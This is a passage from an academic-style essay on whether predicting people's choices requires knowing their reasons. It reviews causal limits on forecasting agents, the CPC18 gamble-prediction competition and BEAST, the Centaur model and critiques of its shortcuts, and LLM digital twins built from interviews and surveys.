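Among past cases in which the agent took decision *d*, *p* is the share in which the feature already had the value that the change imposes and the agent knew exactly what it knows now. The average outcome in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, is *m*. The share of the *d* cases in which the feature had some other value is *q*. The starred letters are the same quantities for *d\**. The first fraction is the worst result the agent could expect from *d* after the change, on any internal model that fits its past behaviour. The second is the best result it could expect from *d\**. If the worst for *d* is better than the best for *d\**, the agent won't choose *d\**. If no pair of decisions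 meets this condition, the observer can't rule out any decision, because internal models that fit the record equally well would lead to different choices.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients are of five equally common kinds, two of which have good blood pressure. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The table shows the share of patients who do well.

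| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After it, on one internal model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After it, on another internal model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lowest possible after it | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Highest possible after it | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Both internal models fit everything the AI has done and every result it has had. But an AI with the first model would keep prescribing treatment 1, while an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0.

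The limits in the last two rows come from the patients whose blood pressure was already good. The second drug changes nothing for them, and both kinds do well on treatment 1, while only one does well on treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other three kinds respond when their blood pressure is good, so they might all do well or all do badly. The AI has no other information about its patients, so both denominators in the test equal 1. To rule out treatment 0, the observer subtracts its highest possible figure from the lowest for treatment 1, which gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The same test for ruling out treatment 1 gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both results are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, and adding more patients would not change this.

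The test is easier to pass if the new conditions were already common. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had good blood pressure from the start, and that 80% of all patients had good blood pressure and did well on treatment 1, compared with 30% for treatment 0. The lowest possible result for treatment 1 would then be 80%. The highest for treatment 0 would be 40%, which is the 30% plus the 10% of patients who did not have good blood pressure from the start. The observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

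Bellot and colleagues also prove that the limits become tighter if the agent is grounded in several environments, which is the formal version of the café's experiments with prices. But if the observer and the agent know only that some feature will change, and not how, past behaviour rules out nothing.

### From AI agents to people

Applying the result to people requires assuming that they choose what seems best to them, have accurate beliefs about their familiar options and know about the change. The forecaster would also need to have seen them try every option, and to measure the results by what they care about. A café's till, for example, records what people buy but not how their stomachs feel afterwards. Bellot and colleagues show that the theory can tolerate some error in an agent's beliefs, or in the observer's measure of its goal, though the limits become wider. But if that measure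 has no known connection with the real goal, past behaviour again rules out nothing.

The theorem leaves out the fact that a forecaster can also learn from other people's choices. If thousands of customers have already encountered lactose-free milk, their orders may show what a similar new customer will do. The theorem therefore doesn't show that predictions based on correlates must fail.

A forecaster can study someone's choices for years and still infer the wrong reasons for them, which is a difficulty for the view that prediction depends on reasons. A forecaster would learn more about why customers buy oat milk by asking them than by collecting another year of receipts.

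Some reasons are much easier to infer from behaviour than others. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had a language model play characters in a simulated world. Each character had one of four motivations, such as wealth or safety, and one of nine belief systems, which combined a moral stance with an attitude to rules. Classifiers trained on the characters' behaviour identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time. The best classifier identified the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Repeatedly collecting things suggests that a character seeks wealth, but a character who helps a stranger might be kind or might expect a favour in return.

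The experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty. The language model often had its evil characters act decently, probably because of its safety training. One of them reported a warden's abuse of prisoners. If a character's assigned beliefs don't affect its actions, no observer could infer them from those actions.

### A competition to predict choices between gambles

Researchers have tested prediction under changed conditions most thoroughly on gambles, such as a choice between $3 for certain and an even chance of $10. They can create new conditions by changing the prizes and odds. In most of this work, they predict the share of people who will choose each option rather than any one person's choice. A model can predict these shares well with no information about individuals.

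*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition called CPC18. Entrants received data on 210 choice problems and had to predict the choices in 60 others, which the organisers kept secret until the deadline. In some problems, people weren't told the odds of one option. People also learned the results of their choices as they went along. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted a model in time.

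The strongest theory in the competition was BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". It simulates people who value each gamble roughly like this:

$$\text{value} = \text{estimated average payoff} + \text{mean of a few imagined outcomes} + \text{random noise}$$

Suppose a simulated person chooses between $9 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. If the person imagines three outcomes of the gamble, there is a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three pay nothing. In that case, leaving out the noise, the person values each option at its average payoff plus the average imagined payoff. That gives 10 + 0 = 10 for the gamble and 9 + 9 = 18 for the certain $9, so the person takes the $9. In the full model, people can also imagine outcomes in biased ways, such as treating them all as equally likely.

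Plonsky and colleagues scored each model by its "equivalent number of observations". A score of 24 means that a researcher would have to observe 24 people's choices before the average of those choices predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

The winner, with a score of 23.7, was a machine-learning system that received BEAST's predictions along with features based on the psychological ideas behind BEAST. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2. When the researchers retrained the winning system without BEAST's predictions, or without the features, it did worse.

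The competition gave theories an advantage because 210 problems are very few for a system that has to learn everything from data. A fairer test of whether correlates are enough to predict choices would use far more problems.

### A larger dataset and a different group of people

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced a dataset of over 240,000 choices by online workers on more than 13,000 problems. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues used these data to train a series of neural networks. They built the first ones to follow existing theories, then removed the restrictions step by step. The network with the fewest restrictions predicted choices better than the other networks and every theory that people had proposed. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, this network's results suggested that people mix several strategies, depending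 on features of the gamble such as its best and worst outcomes.

Peterson and colleagues tested their networks on held-out problems from the same dataset. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested them on other people's choices. They trained models on either the online choices or an earlier laboratory study of 446 participants and 150 problems, and tested each model on both. The table gives the typical error in the predicted share of people choosing an option, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

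| Model | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory choices | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Peterson's network, trained on online choices | 14.2 | 11.5 |
| Laboratory network with added guessing and noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |

The network trained on laboratory choices had more than twice the error on online choices. Peterson's network also did worse on the people it hadn't trained on, even though its training data covered about 90 times as many problems.

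To find out why, Thomas and colleagues looked at the problems where the two groups differed most, which tended to be those where one option was clearly better. In some, the better option was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, so nobody who wanted money had a reason to reject it. In nearly all such cases, 84% to 100% of the laboratory participants chose the better option, compared with 62% to 97% of the online participants.

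The researchers suspected that some online workers were not paying attention. They adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that some people guess and that the rest choose less consistently than people in a laboratory. The adjusted model fitted the online choices best when 28% of people guessed and everyone else's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option) were multiplied by 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants choose an option, this model predicts that 76% of online workers will. The adjustment closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory network and the networks trained online.

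The adjustment shows how an idea about why people behave differently can improve a forecast. But Thomas and colleagues needed some of the online choices to set the two numbers, so they did not predict the change in advance. The idea also gives some support to the view that many choices have no reasons behind them, since a worker who clicks at random has no reason for picking one gamble over the other.

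Theory still helped when data were plentiful. Thomas and colleagues trained another network on the online choices and tested it on the laboratory ones, where its error was 13.9 points. Training the network first on artificial choices generated by BEAST reduced the error to 11.7 points. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that their combination of BEAST and machine learning predicted two large datasets better than neural networks and dozens of psychological models. It also predicted choices in unfamiliar experimental settings better than the results from a familiar setting did.

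### Economic models on unfamiliar lotteries

Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning now predicts bargaining, choices under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models do. Andrews and colleagues, including Liang, asked whether this advantage holds on new data.

Andrews and colleagues gathered 44 samples from 14 earlier papers. The participants had stated the sure amount they would find as good as each of various lotteries, known as their certainty equivalent. The researchers then compared two economic theories with two general-purpose algorithms. The theories were expected utility, in which people weight the value of each prize by its probability, and cumulative prospect theory, in which people also distort the probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The algorithms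 were a random forest, which averages the results of many branching rules, and kernel regression, which relies on the most similar cases in the training data.

When each method was trained and tested on the same sample, the algorithms did better than the theories in 38 of the 44 samples, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

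The methods ranked differently when they were trained on one sample and tested on another. The researchers divided each method's error on the new sample by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to that sample. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two methods did equally well in their best cases, but the random forest did much worse in its worst cases.

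The algorithms transferred less well to new lotteries than to new people. Andrews and colleagues tested them on samples from 30 countries, in which nearly everyone had judged the same lotteries. If the algorithms' earlier poor results had come from learning the quirks of one group of people, they should have done badly here too, but they transferred about as well as the theories. In a 2024 revision of the paper, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues rearranged the same data so that each method trained on one lottery and had to predict another. The theories' advantage became even larger than in the original comparison.

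An example from the 2022 paper shows how this happens. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 at $3. An algorithm that has seen only this lottery can fit it perfectly with the rule "always predict $3". Expected utility can fit it by assuming that an amount of money has a value equal to that amount raised to the power 0.58, since half of 10^0.58 is about 3^0.58. The next lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise $10. People value it at $11. Expected utility gives:

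$$\left(0.1 \times 20^{0.58} + 0.9 \times 10^{0.58}\right)^{1/0.58} \approx 10.9$$

The algorithm still predicts $3 for a lottery that can't pay less than $10.

More varied training data reduce the problem, although the theories need less variety. In three of the 44 samples, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. After training on one of these, the random forest's error was typically about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. After training on any other sample, it was about 1.4 times. The gap also narrowed when the researchers trained on three samples instead of one. These results agree with the café example, where a predictor trained on price changes could handle another one.

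### Reasons or stable regularities

Expected utility contains something like a reason, since it assumes that people want more money. That assumption is enough to keep its forecast above $10 in the example. But a programmer could get much of the same benefit by telling the algorithm to predict the answer as a percentage of the distance from the lower prize to the higher one. Three dollars is 30% of the way from $0 to $10, and 30% of the way from $10 to $20 is $13. This forecast is $2 too high, while the original rule's was $8 too low. The improved algorithm does not represent what anyone wants, though its programmer probably thought about it.

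The other parts of prospect theory look less like reasons. It replaces each probability *p* with a weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

If *δ* is 1 and *γ* is 0.6, the formula treats a 10% chance as a 21% chance. People buy lottery tickets because they want the prize. The formula describes a regularity in how much an unlikely prize influences them, not their reason for buying.

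BEAST is harder to classify. According to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), its four behavioural tendencies are to minimise immediate regret, to make the worst outcome as good as possible, to favour the option most likely to have the best sign (a gain instead of a loss, for example), and to choose as if all outcomes were equally likely. People might well give the first two as their reasons, but few would say they had treated a 1% chance and a 99% chance alike. BEAST also draws each simulated person's settings at random from ranges fitted to a whole population, so it can forecast that 70% of people will take the safe option without representing why any particular person does.

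Dietrich and List's reason-based theory would treat the worst outcome as a property of a gamble that motivates some people and not others. A forecaster would then have to find out which people it motivates, which the studies of gambles mostly don't do. Their results support the claim that predicting well in new conditions requires some structure that relates new options to familiar ones, unless the training data already cover the change. This claim is narrower than the view that prediction depends on reasons, because the structure can come from a person's reasons or from a regularity that holds for most people.

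Regularities of this kind can stop helping when the form of the choice changes. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) removed the numbers and described the options in words, for instance as consistent but unable to offer surprisingly high rewards. Language models that used no behavioural theory predicted people's choices better than those that incorporated BEAST in various ways, including training first on 20,000 numerical choices that BEAST had labelled. BEAST calculates from prizes and probabilities, which a verbal description doesn't include. A person who wants to avoid disappointment can still use that reason to choose between options described without numbers.

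Researchers could test whether a tendency in BEAST is a reason by changing only what would matter to someone who had that reason. Suppose people prefer a safe gamble because they would regret missing a win. If they know beforehand that they won't learn what the rejected gamble would have paid, more of them should reject it. If the share choosing each gamble stays the same, regret was probably just a name for a pattern with another cause.

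## What language models that predict human choices have learned

BEAST and most of its rivals predict only choices between gambles. A language model can try to predict any choice described in words, and researchers use such models in two ways. Some train a model on the choices of thousands of people in psychology experiments. Others build digital twins, in which a general-purpose model answers as one specific person would. Researchers don't program a theory of why people choose as they do into either kind of model. The models may still have learned something about people's reasons from their training, or they may rely on shortcuts.

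### How well Centaur predicts choices

The best-known model of the first kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They gathered 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as plain text. One text begins with instructions to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C, then lists each choice and the points it won or lost.

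The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, by continuing its training on these texts. At each choice, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the key that the participant pressed. Only errors on those keys counted, so Centaur was not trained to predict the instructions or the points. The researchers left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a set of new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. Much of what Centaur has learned about money, risk or slot machines therefore probably comes from Llama's original training text.

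Binz and colleagues scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better. A score of 0.44 means the model typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, because e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64. The table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with models that psychologists designed for each type of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
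|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For the first row, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. For the second, they took a task in which people choose a spaceship and look for treasure on the planet where it lands, and tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets instead. The third row tests Centaur on an experiment with three slot machines. Its training data included experiments with two and with more than three, but none with three. The last row tests a new domain, logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data entirely. Scores in different rows aren't comparable,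 since some choices are harder to predict than others.

These results are impressive, but the comparison put the psychologists' models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such a model to one person's early choices and use it to predict that person's later ones. Binz and colleagues fitted them to other participants' choices, so the models could not adjust to the individual in the usual way.

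More recent work suggests that this kind of training helps much less outside familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller language models on Centaur's data. On new participants in the familiar experiments, all fourteen predicted better than the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 experiments outside the training data. Size made little difference in the familiar experiments, where a model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it, but larger models were clearly better on the new ones. Centaur is five times the size of the largest model in this study, so it may transfer better. Still, much of what the smaller models learned seems specific to the experiments they trained on.

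### Whether Centaur relies on a shortcut

A person's earlier choices in an experiment often predict the next one. Someone who has chosen machine C six times in a row will probably choose it again, whether C pays well or the person has stopped paying attention. A model could predict this from the run of Cs alone, without information about the person's goal.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur after removing either the task description or the person's earlier choices from its input. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models in some experiments without the task description, but did worse than those models in others without the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

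*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tests Centaur on three altered versions of each of the four tasks where it had fitted people's choices best. In one task, participants see trees with more or fewer leaves and branches, and learn which kinds grow well in each of two gardens. They press I to plant a tree and J to reject it. In the first version, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points. In the second, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. In the third, they left only the sequence of key presses.

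Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it was given only the participants' key presses. But it did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the intact text, so it had been using some of the removed information. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions.

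The false instruction is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. Liu and Ding argued that a model that understood the instruction would always answer J. But the record below it came from participants who had never seen the instruction and had pressed both keys. A forecaster who has watched someone ignore a rule fifty times should expect them to ignore it again, however well the forecaster understands the rule. Deleting the instructions also leaves plenty of clues. The record of the gardening task, for example, mentions how many points the participant would have earned by planting a tree they rejected. The keys-only condition is the best evidence of a shortcut, since it removes everything about trees and points. Predicting from the keys alone worked on only half of the tasks, and Centaur had been unusually successful on those to begin with.

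Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study. He thought that a test on four tasks did not refute the wider research programme, but did shift the burden of proof to those who make strong claims for Centaur. Centaur's developers had not answered the magazine's questions when it published the article.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on eight of their smaller models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when it can read only part of the text:

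$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{intact}}}$$

*NLL* is the negative log-likelihood, *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the score for guessing, which is 0.69 with two options. If a model scores 0.44 on the intact text and 0.60 on the altered text, *R* is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36, so the model keeps about a third of its advantage over guessing.

| What the model could read | Advantage kept (*R*) |
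|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The same sentences, with vague words in place of details | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

In the third row, "some points" might replace "50 points", and "a shape" might replace "a small white triangle". A short note in the last two conditions still listed the available keys. Removing the instructions made predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. Removing the details of what participants saw and won made them worse by more than all the other removals combined, which is hard to explain if the models were mainly continuing a pattern of key presses.

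A model that scores below zero must be making confident mistakes, because a forecaster with no information can score zero by guessing. The unfamiliar wording may have misled the models, which had never seen texts with the details blurred. The test shows that these models depend on the details, but measuring how well a model could predict from earlier choices alone would require training one on only those choices.

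Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out from three objects, such as a kite, a flan and a jar, and each set is unrelated to the one before. Shuffling made almost no difference to the trained models' predictions. It did change their predictions in another experiment, where people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on their last answer. The models had apparently learned when order matters, which simply copying recent choices would not explain.

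These results make a crude shortcut unlikely for most experiments. But they don't show that the models represent reasons, because a model can use the details of an experiment without representing what anyone wants. Suppose a machine gives 50 points and the model raises the probability that the participant will choose it again. The model might represent the participant as wanting points, or it might have learned only that people tend to choose a machine again after it shows a large number. Similarly, the café's till could learn how customers respond to prices without any information about their budgets.

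### Letting Centaur make the choices

In all of these tests, the model predicts one choice at a time and is shown what the person did before it predicts the next. This can make a poor model look good. Suppose someone plays machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices that machine 2 has started to pay better, and plays that for the other 45. The rule "they will do the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but it misses the switch, which was the only choice that depended on the player's reason, to win. If the rule had to generate the choices itself, starting from machine 1, it would never switch.

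*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur by letting it play by itself and giving it the results of its own choices. In a game where the better of two machines changes halfway through, Centaur often adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the original machine. Llama had been worse than Centaur at predicting single choices, but it adapted more like the comparison player. That player was a simple learning formula rather than a person, which limits what this game shows about people.

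Two other tasks used human data. In one, people explore unfamiliar machines more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted their individual choices about as well as the psychologists' model did, but when it played by itself, it did not explore more with six choices left than with one. The other task was a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, and Centaur made far more errors on it than people do.

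Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the task with machines to explore. In their own simulations, Centaur won about as many points as people (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. It isn't clear why the two teams' results differ. The disagreement matters more for using Centaur as a stand-in for participants, one of the uses Binz and colleagues propose, than for forecasting a person's next choice when all the earlier ones can be observed.

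Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur for strange behaviour, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report for *Science* (O'Grady, 2025). His team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people commonly manage about seven, and they could get it to respond in a millisecond in a reaction-time test.

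Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, make three objections. First, Binz and colleagues didn't put Centaur through severe tests, so nobody knows whether it reproduces many of the effects that matter to psychological theory. Second, Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, so it behaves implausibly when someone changes an experiment slightly or gives it an absurd instruction. Third, even if it behaved like a person in such cases, psychologists would have learned little, because predicting behaviour doesn't explain it.

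The second objection is the most relevant to forecasting. People can't base choices on what they have forgotten, so a shopper who has lost track of the first five prices will choose from the ones she remembers. A predictor without this memory limit may do well on ordinary shopping lists, where the limit rarely matters, but badly on very long ones. The third objection, much like Carroll's reply to Anderson, is about what science is for, and it doesn't count against Centaur as a forecaster.

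Bowers's point about explanation also applies to a claim about Centaur's internal workings. Binz and colleagues found that its activations predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, though they had trained it only on people's choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models without that training could also match brain activity closely. On the task with spaceships and planets, some models given only a description of the task came close to Centaur's accuracy. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against concluding from similar behaviour that two systems work in similar ways, since birds and aeroplanes both fly but aeroplanes don't flap their wings.

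No one yet knows whether Centaur encodes people's reasons. Finding out would take experiments on the model's activations, and Binz and colleagues list the study of its internal representations as future work.

### A written strategy that matched Centaur

Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur can help researchers write an explicit account of how people choose. They used an experiment in which participants compared two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had each rated both products good or bad.

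The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people count the good ratings and, if the products are level, go by the most reliable expert. Psychologists already knew both of these rules of thumb but, as far as Binz and colleagues were aware, nobody had combined them in this way. The researchers turned the suggestion into a formula and compared it with other models using the Akaike information criterion:

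$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

*L* is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices, and *k* is the number of settings the researchers fitted to the data. A lower score is better, and each extra setting raises the score unless it improves the fit enough to compensate. The strategy scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

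The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the strategy did not. In one, the best and worst experts liked product A, and everyone except the best expert liked product B. B had three good ratings to A's two, so the strategy predicted B, but the participant chose A. The other cases were similar. People sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority, even when there was no tie to break. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average. The revised strategy scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

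This result is evidence for both sides of the argument about reasons. Centaur predicted the choices before anybody had written down the right strategy, so accurate prediction did not require explicit variables for what the participants cared about. But once researchers had found the strategy, it predicted the choices in this experiment as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. The strategy used only two considerations, "more experts liked it" and "the best expert liked it", which a participant could easily give as reasons. Researchers found the strategy by examining this experiment and tested it on the same one, so it still needs to be tested on new choices. Comparing products by four ratings is also much simpler than most decisions outside a laboratory.

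### Interviews, surveys and demographic facts

Centaur adjusts to a participant only within a single session, because its training data don't link the same person's choices across experiments. A digital twin, by contrast, should be able to predict what someone will do in situations they have never faced, if its information about them includes their reasons.

In the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave language models the transcripts of two-hour interviews. An AI interviewer had asked each participant to tell their life story and discuss topics such as race and policing, with follow-up questions that depended on the answers. When predicting participants' answers to a national survey of attitudes and circumstances, models given these transcripts reached a relative accuracy of 85%. Models given only the person's age, gender, race and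 political ideology reached 71%, and models given a short self-description reached 70%.

Park and colleagues repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for a 2026 revision. Twins given interviews matched the participant's exact answer 69.4% of the time. Twins given demographic facts did so 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% from guessing the most common answer for everyone. In the first version, interviews had also been more useful than people's survey answers, but in the revision the two worked equally well, and giving a twin both added about three points.

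Peng and colleagues got a much less encouraging result across 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. Giving a twin over 500 of a person's answers, rather than demographic facts alone, raised its accuracy only from 0.746 to 0.748, a difference that could easily be chance. It did raise the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197.

The scoring rules explain some of the disagreement. Park and colleagues gave credit on the national survey only for the exact answer, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. Partial credit favours a twin that always gives a safe answer near the middle, so it hides much of what personal data can add.

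Scoring can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues also predicted personality scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average error of 0.65 for demographic twins and 0.47 for twins with interviews and surveys. Under Peng's rule, these errors correspond to accuracies of 0.84 and 0.88. The gap between them is still about twenty times the one Peng and colleagues found.

The two teams also used different baselines. Park's demographic twins used only a few facts about each person, while Peng's used 14, including income, education, religion and political party. Those 14 include many of the facts that an interview would bring out.

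The most important difference is probably in the questions. The national survey covers people's backgrounds and views, as did the interviews. Park and colleagues removed duplicate questions, but they estimate that the interviews still contain the answer to about one survey item in ten and provide a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can reasonably infer that they probably have no supervisor at work, which is a fact about their life rather than a choice.

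Peng and colleagues asked people about things they had not seen before, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. These questions are closer to choice prediction, although most of the answers were still people's reports of what they thought or would do, not observations of what they did. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in their first version partly because they calculated them across the questions that one person answered. Peng and colleagues calculated them across the people who answered one question, which is a harder test of whether a twin's predictions distinguish one person from another.

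### Signs that the twins follow a stereotype or the textbook

In Peng and colleagues' study, even a twin with 500 answers to draw on behaved more like a generic member of the person's demographic group than like the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.252 from those of the people they represented, by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information, and by 0.132 from those of twins with demographic facts alone.

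Park and colleagues repeated these comparisons on the national survey and found that richer data largely fixed the problem there. Demographic twins matched the answers of a model with no personal information 75% of the time, and the person's own answers 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Twins can therefore represent an individual when they have information relevant to the question.

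A second pattern in Peng's results looks like a shortcut. The default effect is people's tendency to stay with an option already selected for them. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment but none in a newly designed one. They also tended to agree with the published literature in other studies where it made a clear prediction. Language models train on text that probably includes these published experiments and their results, so the twins may have reproduced a finding from that text. If they had represented whatever makes people accept a default, they should have shown the effect in both experiments.

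The twins were also too well informed and too rational. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they did not show two common biases that make people's choice between two products depend on which third product is on offer. The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may contribute to this. The Centaur team has since collected a larger dataset, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the team found models without assistant training predicted people better than versions with it.

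Peng's twins still performed poorly when the team tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. The best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. The twins did worse when built on Centaur, although Peng and colleagues suggest that this may be because the underlying Llama model is weaker or because they formatted the text differently from Centaur's training data.

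### Whether it helps to describe what a person values

If a digital twin needs a person's reasons, a description of that person's values should help it more than a longer list of facts. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) tested this in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*. They used a language model to turn each person's survey answers into three profiles, for 100 people from the dataset Peng and colleagues used.

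The background profile describes who the person is and what they know and believe. The reasoning profile describes how they make decisions, such as whether they enjoy thinking hard or want quick answers. The values profile covers what they care about, including their budget, their attitude to risk, their patience and how they treat other people. The researchers gave different combinations of profiles to two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and asked them to predict 120 held-back answers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

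| Profile added | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Values, to background alone | +1.19 | +1.46 |
| Values, to background and reasoning | +1.44 | +1.22 |
| Reasoning, to background alone | +0.34 | +0.08 |
| Reasoning, to background and values | +0.59 | −0.17 |

The four gains from the values profile are small, each equivalent to fewer than two of the 120 answers, but all are statistically significant. None of the changes from the reasoning profile is significant. Since what someone values is much closer to a reason than how carefully they think, this looks like limited support for the view that prediction depends on reasons.

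The gains also came almost entirely from the 40 of the 120 answers that were about prices, where the values profile added between 2.4 and 3.4 points. It made no significant difference on the other 80, which tested for common biases in judgement. The profile includes the person's earlier answers about how much they would pay for things. If a woman has said that she wouldn't pay $5 for a jar of honey, a model can predict that she won't pay $6 for a similar jar without modelling her values. The improvement may therefore come from the profile's record of past behaviour rather than from information about values.

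Ye and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they didn't test the values profile without the price answers. They also had no control for the extra text, so other relevant information might have helped as much. When they gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, instead of letting prices count for a third of the total, most of the overall gains were no longer significant.

Another of their comparisons counts against the idea that twins benefit from a deeper interpretation of the person. For one version of the profiles, the model could use only what people had directly stated. For another, it was told to draw bold inferences, for example from gaps between what people said about themselves and how they acted in economic games. The bolder version was not significantly more accurate, in the statistical sense. The profiles may have contained bad inferences, or the models making the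 predictions may have been too weak to use good ones.

### What people say and what they do with real money

The economic games in Park's study are a harder test of whether a person's account of themselves helps to predict their choices. Participants decided how much money to keep or share, and whether to trust or cooperate with another player. Their decisions affected what they earned. In a two-hour interview, people reveal a good deal about how they see themselves and what they believe they owe to others. If the values they express guide their decisions, the interview should help a digital twin predict who will share.

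Interviews did not make the language-model twins more accurate. Their average error was 0.28 with interviews and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Twins with richer information were somewhat worse at telling generous players from selfish ones. Their forecasts correlated with people's choices at 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.56 or 0.57 for twins with demographic facts or a short self-description. People's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so there were stable differences between players to predict.

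The twins erred partly because they too strongly favoured whatever earned the most money, and giving them more personal information did not correct this. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on the participants' own responses. Its average error fell to 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and it overstated people's generosity.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. A man might sincerely tell an interviewer that he believes in sharing, and share when his neighbours are watching, partly because he wants them to think well of him. In an anonymous game he might keep the money. A model of him that relies on his stated value would miss his concern for his reputation, on which his choice depends.

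## Whether accurate prediction shows knowledge of a person's good

A better digital twin might predict that the man who says he believes in sharing will keep the money whenever nobody is watching. Even if it predicted every choice he makes in an anonymous game, its makers would still not know whether keeping the money is good for him. He might be better off keeping it or living up to what he told the interviewer.

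### Four claims about a bag of crisps

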